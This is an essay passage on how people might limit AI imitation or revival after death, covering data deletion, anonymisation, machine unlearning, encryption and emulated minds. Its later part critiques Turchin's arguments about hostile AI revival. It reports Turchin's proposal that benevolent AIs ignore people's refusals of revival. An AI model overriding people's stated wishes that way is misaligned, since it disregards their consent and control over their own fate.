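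Imitating someone's manner seems to take more data. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 72,652 of one volunteer's private messages, spanning ten years. They gave an imitation the most recent year of messages, then added earlier years one at a time, and measured how much its wording overlapped with the volunteer's real replies. The overlap grew until the imitation had about eight years of messages, then levelled off and dipped slightly. Deleting a decade-old conversation would therefore do little to hinder an imitator who has the recent ones. Guo and colleagues didn't test an imitation given only old messages, and results from a single volunteer may not hold for others.

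### Ruth deletes everything she can

Suppose a retired teacher called Ruth decides to leave no data behind. The figures for her are illustrative. She has sent 40,000 messages of about ten words each, or 400,000 words, and has written a 100,000-word diary that nobody else has seen. Her husband, her sister and one friend received 60 per cent of the messages and keep all of them. Everyone else received the other 40 per cent and keeps half. A few people could realistically hold most of the messages. In Wellyanto's archive, the typical conversation had five messages and the longest had 10,004.

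| Trace | Before | After Ruth deletes everything she controls |
|---|---|---|
| Words in messages she sent | 400,000 | 320,000 |
| Words in her diary | 100,000 | None |
| Voice notes she sent | 200 | 160 |
| Photographs | 6,000 | 900 that she had sent to others |
| Search history | Ten years | None, if the company really erases it |

Ruth's messages would still contain as many words as about 250 of the shortened interviews, although everyday messages reveal less per word than answers to an interviewer. One of her voice notes would be enough to clone her voice. If her husband and sister erased everything and only the friend kept 8,000 messages, an imitator would have 80,000 words. To leave only 1,300 words, her correspondents would have to erase 99.7 per cent of what she sent them.

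Ruth would do better to spend an afternoon burning her diary than a year asking people to clear their phones. If the diary was the only record that she once gave up a child for adoption, an interrogator without it could only guess based on women like her. Deletion works well for secrets that only one person recorded, but badly for preventing an imitation of how someone talks to friends.

She could have reduced the rest by never creating lasting copies. Some messaging apps can erase each message from both phones after a week, which would have left her friends little to keep.

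If Ruth's friends deleted all her messages, their own posts would remain. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017) reports that a person's social ties alone allow 95 per cent of the maximum possible accuracy in predicting what the person does online. This is a theoretical limit, and working programs may fall well short of it. It also concerns everyday online activity, and a friend's posts would not mention the adoption.

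### Text with the names removed

Companies and researchers often remove names from people's words instead of deleting the words. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools that do this on invented texts. A language model guessed personal attributes from the cleaned texts, and the researchers calculated how easily those attributes would single someone out among the American population. Even the best tools were far from perfect, particularly when a text gave names or numbers in an unusual form, or when ordinary details together pointed to one person. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that even after every name and explicit disclosure is removed, a model can still infer sensitive demographic attributes from the style of the remaining text.

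Strangers can sometimes identify the author. Wen and Li mention an earlier system that identified 9 of 33 scientists in a set of anonymised interviews. That rate is far higher than Wen and Li could verify for the whole set, probably because scientists describe work they have also published.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) proposes a stronger defence. It uses a language model with web search as an attacker to find which details identify the person, then repeatedly rewrites those details. A post about paying 28 for karak at a particular roundabout might become a post about buying tea on the way home. This could stop a stranger from adding Ruth's anonymous posts to a file about her, but it does nothing against a builder who already knows whose words they are, such as a relative with the original messages.

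### Making a model forget

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The reliable way is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, which *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) calls exact unlearning and describes as very computationally intensive. Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters, which is much quicker but can leave traces of the data.

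Further training can bring forgotten material back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models made to forget a set of texts still tended to recover them after training on harmless texts that did not include the forgotten material. A model that had never seen the material would have nothing to recover, so approximate unlearning had apparently hidden the content without removing it. Anyone who can download and train a model could recover material this way without the original texts.

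In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) found similar traces in image-recognition models. After unlearning, a model could still recognise a slightly altered version of a removed picture, even where a model retrained without the picture could not. They argue that some of this is inevitable in such models, but report that an extra training step prevented it in their tests. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, concludes that researchers still poorly understand how accurate most unlearning methods are and whether anyone can certify that the data has gone.

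These failures matter most for people whose lives are described on the public web, since a general model may have learned about them in training. A griefbot made from private letters is easier to destroy. Guo and colleagues left the shared model unchanged and trained a small set of extra parameters on the volunteer's messages, so a company that worked this way could delete that one file. Wellyanto's system needed no training because it looked up old messages. When the study ended, the researchers destroyed the processed messages and the search index. The language model they used has since been retired, so nobody can run that imitation again. But the author's correspondents presumably still have their side of the conversations, and anyone who collected them could build another one.

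### Keeping an archive under lock

Someone who doesn't want to destroy their records can encrypt them, which scrambles the files so that only a person with the key, a long secret number, can read them. If Ruth keeps the only key in her head or on a device that nobody else can open, she can use her records until she dies, when they become unreadable, as if deleted. Encryption protects only the encrypted copy, however, and a thief could store the scrambled files in the hope that somebody will one day break the method.

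If she wants her granddaughter to read the diary, she can divide the key among trustees. In a common technique, the key is one point on a curve, and five trustees each get a different point on it. Any three of their points determine the key, while two leave every possible key equally likely. Suppose that, over thirty years, each trustee independently has a 10 per cent chance of being bribed or hacked and a 20 per cent chance of losing their share. The chance that a thief obtains three shares is about 0.9 per cent, and the chance that too few shares survive to open the diary is about 6 per cent. If a single trustee held the whole key, the chances of theft and loss would be 10 and 20 per cent.

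Trustees can also work to a time limit, after which access should end. Archives typically do the reverse, closing private papers for some decades and opening them when the people mentioned are dead. For someone afraid of conscious reconstruction, that would release the material just as the technology might be arriving. Ruth could let her family read the diary for twenty years and then have the trustees destroy their shares, though a grandchild who had copied it out could still keep the copy.

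### Theft of mind files

A complete brain scan would need much stronger protection than a diary. Hanson expects most emulated people to fear "mind-theft" as a route to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments, though he thinks they would have many ways to prevent it. Cheap copying would protect them from accidents but make theft harder to prevent. He expects they could afford to archive a copy at least every five minutes of subjective time, or about 105,000 copies per subjective year. If a person kept all of these and each had a one in a million chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent.

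The possibility of suffering on a vast scale strengthens the case for encrypting mind files. A thief could start any number of copies, and the owner might never notice because the original would still be there. Nobody could recall the copies, so precautions have to work before the first theft. They are worth taking even if there is only a small chance that the program could feel, since encrypting a stored file takes very little effort. Encryption might not greatly reduce the total amount of cruelty, because a sadist could invent victims, but it would keep a particular person from being one.

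Encryption alone can't protect a running mind, because a computer normally has to decrypt a program to run it, and whoever owns the computer can then read it. In *Secure homes for digital people*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes giving the mind a simple virtual home that it controls, where it could refuse messages or pause itself for as long as it liked. A technique called obfuscation would then turn the mind and its home into a single program that others could run but not read or alter.

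At present this protection would slow the program by a factor of around ten billion. If a copy costs $2 an hour to run, a protected one would cost $20 billion an hour. Christiano thinks better methods might bring the factor down to two, or only to ten or ten thousand. Even at two, a protected worker would cost $4 an hour and lose her job to an unprotected one wherever competition had pushed wages down to the running cost. He expects most digital people would never have this protection.

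A thief could still save the mind's state and replay it with a billion different messages until one persuaded it to cooperate. To prevent this, Christiano would add a small tamper-resistant device that signs every message together with a number that only goes up. The program would accept a message only if it carried the next number. If the thief restored yesterday's state, the device's number would be too high, and the mind would refuse to run. Running a second copy would require a second device, which the mind would have to approve.

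The scheme relies on hardware that nobody can break into, but *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* notes that attackers have broken many secure devices. The paper suggests that openly published designs from several manufacturers, with inspection and shielding, might stop all but the most determined attackers.

None of this would protect a dead person from whoever makes the first scan, because the scanner would have to apply the cryptography. Someone in Kiriluk's position, with a brain in storage, depends on controls over access to the building and over the people who run it. The cryptography also has a serious drawback, because a torturer could use it to hide victims from inspectors.

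### What deletion costs

The author whom Wellyanto's system imitated removed sensitive conversations from his archive by hand, which meant rereading exchanges with former partners and confidences from friends who had since died. Reading 434,085 messages at two seconds each would take about 240 hours. People who can't face that will probably delete either everything or nothing.

Ruth's husband and sister would lose most of her photographs and the only account of her life in her own words. They would also lose evidence. If someone published a false confession in her voice, her diary might be the best proof that she was somewhere else at the time, and her family would no longer have it.

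When data is deleted, historians lose material they can't replace. The University of Helsinki's *Mining the dead* argues that online platforms have become records of people's lives and deaths, and calls the erasure of Twitter archives politically dangerous. Much of this material will disappear anyway as companies fail and devices break. Most start-ups that offered chatbots of the dead closed long before they could pass anything on to a new generation. But people can't rely on decay instead of deletion, because it may destroy the wedding photographs and leave the message that Ruth most regretted.

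Samuel Pepys's diary, which partly inspired Wellyanto's archive, illustrates what both sides could lose. He wrote it in shorthand, and nobody published it until 1825, more than a century after his death. It is now one of the main sources on London during the plague and the Great Fire, and it also exposes the affairs he hid from his wife.

Deletion does the most harm to people who would welcome being brought back by someone they trust. Each letter they delete leaves a future builder with more to guess. Anyone who is undecided would do better to leave an encrypted archive with trustees, who can still destroy it later, because deletion can't be reversed.

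## Does refusing revival leave only hostile revivers?

In the paper on resurrecting the dead by simulating the past, Turchin argues that someone who refuses revival for fear that an evil AI will revive and torture her "paradoxically only increases her chances" of that fate. Suppose that Ruth, the retired teacher, has this fear and forbids anyone to revive her. A benevolent AI will obey her instruction and an evil one will ignore it, so if she ever wakes up, an evil AI will have revived her. Turchin concludes that benevolent AIs probably shouldn't take her refusal literally.

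One sentence earlier, he claims only that she increases the relative chances, which is a much weaker claim.

### The share and the chance

Suppose that if Ruth does nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that a benevolent agent revives her and a 1 per cent chance that a hostile one does, and that at most one of them does. Nobody knows the real figures, but these are enough to test the argument.

| What Ruth does | Benevolent revival | Hostile revival | No revival | Hostile share of revivals |
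|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 1% | 89% | 1 in 11 |
| Forbids revival, and only benevolent agents obey | 0% | 1% | 99% | All |
| Deletes enough data to halve both chances | 5% | 0.5% | 94.5% | 1 in 11 |
| Does both | 0% | 0.5% | 99.5% | All |

Turchin is right about the last column. Ruth's refusal raises the share of revivals that are hostile from 1 in 11 to all of them. But her chance of a hostile revival is still 1 per cent, because the hostile agent would ignore her refusal. If 1,000 people like Ruth all refused, ten of them would be revived by hostile agents, the same number as if none had refused.

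By refusing, she does lose the 10 per cent chance of a good revival. She gains nothing in return if her only reason was fear of an evil AI, but if she also didn't want a kind stranger to bring her back, the refusal achieves that.

Deletion is different because it reduces the chance of a hostile revival. Let G be how good a benevolent revival would be for Ruth and H be how bad a hostile one would be. Doing nothing is worth 0.10G − 0.01H to her on average and deletion is worth 0.05G − 0.005H, so deletion is better if H is more than ten times G. Many people would think that centuries of torture are more than ten times as bad as a second life is good.

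G is hard to value, however. Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, argues that waking in the distant future would probably change a person's core preferences, and that nobody can know in advance what life there would be like. Ruth would have to judge such a life by her current preferences.

Deletion is also unlikely to reduce the chances of benevolent and hostile revival by the same proportion. A careful reviver might decline to build Ruth from thin records, while a cruel one might settle for a rough likeness. If deletion cut the chance of benevolent revival to 2 per cent and of hostile revival to 0.8 per cent, the hostile share of the total would rise to 2 in 7, even though hostile revival had become less likely.

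Some revivers counted as hostile are merely indifferent, such as a company that wants cheap workers but obeys the law. If such companies accounted for 0.4 percentage points of Ruth's 1 per cent danger, a legally binding refusal would cut that danger to 0.6 per cent, though the hostile share would still be 100 per cent.

Turchin's benevolent AIs don't always respect refusals either. He suggests that one of them could split a person who didn't want to live into two personalities, keep the one that wanted to live, and switch off the other. If there are many universes, he also expects some to have an ethics more favourable to revival. Under his proposal not to take refusals literally, benevolent AIs would revive Ruth. The share of her possible revivals that were hostile would fall back to 1 in 11, but her chance of a hostile revival would still be 1 per cent, so overriding her wishes wouldn't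 protect her.

### When the share would matter

The share applies to Ruth's situation after she has been revived. If she woke with no idea who had revived her, and remembered refusing, she should expect a hostile reviver. When she makes the decision during her life, she also has to count the futures in which nobody revives her.

The share would matter in advance only if Ruth had a reason to leave those futures out, and some views of personal identity might supply one. In *Back to the Future*, Turchin considers which of the main theories make hostile revival a threat to the person who died. If a person is a single continuing consciousness that ends at death, a torturer could only create someone else who resembled Ruth. If nobody persists from one moment to the next, the victim is also someone else. If there is only one person in all conscious life, as Zuboff believes, Ruth will have every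 experience there is, whatever she writes in her instruction.

That leaves a theory based on memory. On this theory, Ruth's next moment is any experience, anywhere, that includes a memory of the present moment as the one just before it. No physical process has to connect the two, and one moment can have many successors.

Turchin combines this with the self-sampling assumption, under which people who don't know which of several observers they are should reason as if they were a random pick from all of them. If 100 copies of Ruth wake in boxes that look the same from inside, and 99 of the boxes are red outside and one is green, each copy should be 99 per cent confident that her box is red. Turchin applies the same rule to the future, so if one of Ruth's eleven successors is in torment, she should expect torment with a probability of 1 in 11.

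His argument is strongest when it combines the two ideas. A future in which nobody revives Ruth contains no successor she could become, so it gets no weight. Refusing would then raise her risk of torture from 1 in 11 to certainty.

But ignoring futures without successors leads to terrible choices in other cases. It implies that Ruth should agree to an operation that kills 99 patients in 100 under the anaesthetic and cures the rest of a mild headache, since she has no headache in any future in which she wakes. Averaging over moments of experience leads to a similar mistake. A prisoner who faces an hour of agony and then death would be mad to add a thousand years of slightly milder agony, even though doing so would improve his average moment.

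Defenders of counting by shares have two replies. One comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which says the universe keeps splitting into branches. Each branch has only a fraction of the weight of the one it came from, yet nobody makes decisions as though they were dwindling. But all the branches in which Ruth is alive are hers, and their weights add up to what she had before the split, minus the weight of any branches where she dies.

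The other reply is that if we count total chances, people could improve their chances of revival by forgetting. If only memory connects a person with her successors, someone who forgot a distinguishing detail would become identical to near-copies of herself in other universes and could count their futures as her own. Her total chance of revival would rise even though nobody had done more to revive her.

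Forgetting distorts shares just as badly, though. Suppose Ruth refused revival in only one of two otherwise identical universes. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the Ruth who refused has one successor, a hostile reviver's victim. The other Ruth has eleven, one of them a victim. If the first Ruth forgot that she had ever refused, their memories would match, and they would share twelve successors, two of them victims. Her chance of torture would fall from certainty to 1 in 6, though no AI in either universe had changed its plans. Both ways of counting go wrong if memory alone determines who a person's successors are, which is a reason to doubt that theory of identity.

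### Rescue by copying

If prospects did depend on shares, other people could improve them by making more copies. Turchin proposes using this against hostile AIs.

Suppose a hostile AI is torturing Ruth in a universe that nobody else can reach. A benevolent AI in another universe creates 1,000 copies of her next moment, in which she remembers the torture but the pain has stopped or greatly eased. The hostile AI creates one next moment, in which the torture continues. The suffering Ruth therefore has 1,001 successors, 1,000 of them safe, so by self-sampling she should be 99.9 per cent confident of being free an instant later. The benevolent AI then gives each copy an increasingly happy life, merging some of them to save computing, and repeats the procedure for every further moment of torture.

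One copy per moment would eventually be enough, because Ruth's chance of still being with the hostile AI would halve with each moment, falling to 1 in 1,024 after ten.

The benevolent AI can't see into the other universe, so it doesn't know whom to rescue. It would have to create next moments for every possible sufferer by generating minds at random. This is far too much work for one AI, so Turchin imagines benevolent AIs in many universes each doing a random part of it, without any contact, and expecting the others to do the rest. He regards this as the same operation as resurrecting all the dead. Refusing every revival would therefore also turn away Ruth's rescuers. If the theory were true, refusing could make hostile revival worse in this way.

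The theory works only if every possible universe exists, a copy of Ruth is as much Ruth as the original is, and her chance of finding herself somewhere depends on the number of copies there. It also requires benevolent AIs to have far more computing power than hostile ones. Turchin's evidence for this last point is that most people are not in agony now, which would be surprising if hostile AIs controlled most of the minds that ever exist. But most people haven't just woken up in paradise either. By the same reasoning, benevolent AIs don't control most minds, though his rescue requires them to.

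Turchin concedes that a hostile AI might keep a victim by spending all the resources of its universe on one person chosen at random. He also concedes that the rescue would take almost all of the benevolent AIs' resources, which they could otherwise use to create much happier people.

An earlier version, the online post *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, had the benevolent AI copy the moment of suffering itself, so each rescue began by creating 1,000 more moments of suffering. After readers objected, Turchin changed the plan to start with the moment after the suffering.

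The change doesn't answer the main objection, which one reader put as "The person who experienced suffering still experienced suffering." Turchin replied that the plan can't reduce the number of suffering moments and only creates a way out of each one. If the hostile AI runs Ruth through a million moments of torture, all million still happen. At every step there is a Ruth who remembers the last torment and finds that it hasn't stopped, and 1,000 happy women with the same memories do nothing to help her.

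Parfit's view doesn't help the rescue either, since adding happy successors doesn't remove Ruth's reason to dread what happens to the one in torment. Another reader of the post said that if they were in intense pain, they would take no comfort from the happiness of people who had once been just like them.

Turchin hopes that hostile AIs would give up if they knew they would lose their victims. But a sadistic AI would lose nothing, because the Ruth in its own computer would go on suffering.

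Turchin also uses the idea of random minds to argue that deleting one's records is no protection if a hostile AI creates every possible person. This is true but very unlikely to matter within a single universe. He estimates that a mind file is around 10¹⁵ bytes, so the odds against a random file matching Ruth are a number more than 300 trillion digits long. An AI trying to recreate Ruth in particular would need her records, and one that created every possible person would do so regardless of anything she had done.

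### Freezing, medicine and the way out

Cryonics, the freezing of a body or brain after death in the hope of later revival, raises the same problem. Robert Ettinger, who first seriously proposed it in 1964, thought nobody could lose by trying it, because at worst the frozen would stay dead, as they would have if buried.

Story objects that the frozen could lose badly by waking in what he calls a Trap Situation, in which life has permanently stopped being worth living and the person can't end it. His example is future researchers who want to learn about the past and don't mind hurting the people they study. According to the Prindle Institute essay about the depressed upload, dying without preservation "will certainly not lead to a Trap Situation". "Certainly" is too strong if someone could build a conscious reconstruction from traces alone, but the essay is right if revival requires a preserved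 brain. In that case, both of Ruth's chances fall to zero if she declines to be frozen, leaving no revivals for hostile agents to have a share of.

Advocates of preservation reply that fear of hostile revival is largely a general argument against prolonging life. A malaria drug lets a child live into decades when a hostile AI might exist and seize her, yet nobody would withhold it for that reason. The fear would count against preservation in particular only if such an AI had some reason to take the frozen and leave the living alone.

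LessWrong user annabelle raised a version of this point in *annabelle's shortform* when she asked how cryonics could still make sense. She argued that as AI catastrophe becomes likelier, the frozen are more likely either to perish with everyone else or to wake in the power of an AI that wants humans for its own purposes, such as trade. A customer of the cryonics company Alcor answered that the living are just as exposed. Freezing damages the brain, so an AI that wanted human minds would probably find it easier to scan intact ones.

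Thau (2020) argues that a longer life is a benefit as long as the added part is worth living. That condition applies to medicine as much as to cryonics, so the comparison between them holds in that important respect. If a hostile AI appears this century, a newborn saved from malaria may also be more likely to encounter it than a cryonically preserved pensioner.

The drug, however, will probably give the child decades of ordinary life, which easily outweigh a 1 per cent risk of something terrible at the end unless that outcome is extraordinarily bad. Freezing benefits Ruth only if someone revives her, so she has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome to weigh against the same risk. She can therefore consistently give the child the drug and refuse to be frozen.

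The larger difference is whether the victim could end their own life. Ettinger assumed that anyone who disliked the future "can then destroy themselves". Story replies that captors could prevent this, and that even a well-meaning society might forbid suicide to protect people, without foreseeing how miserable someone from our century might be.

Living people can also be trapped. Story mentions patients with late-stage Alzheimer's disease and untreatable depression, and prisoners whose captors are slowly torturing them to death. But their bodies eventually fail, whereas a program can keep running.

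How much this difference matters depends on the captor. In the LessWrong exchange, one commenter said that living people could still choose death if an AI announced that it was going to upload them. The Alcor customer thought a superintelligence would be unlikely to announce this if doing so would lose it people. The living have little advantage over the frozen against an enemy that capable, but a large one against a slower threat, such as a government turning cruel or a bankrupt company selling its files. They can see such a threat coming, leave the country or go to court.

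Frozen people depend on others to act for them. Cryonics customers normally leave instructions about when to revive them, and the Alcor customer thought people might also be able to leave an order to destroy their brains in certain circumstances. The customer would trust the company to carry out such an order only if a competent employee they knew well had personally promised to do so.

Unlike Ruth's instruction, such an order doesn't depend on the reviver obeying it. A custodian can destroy the brain, or trustees can destroy their shares of an encryption key, before any hostile agent arrives, and that would reduce the 1 per cent.
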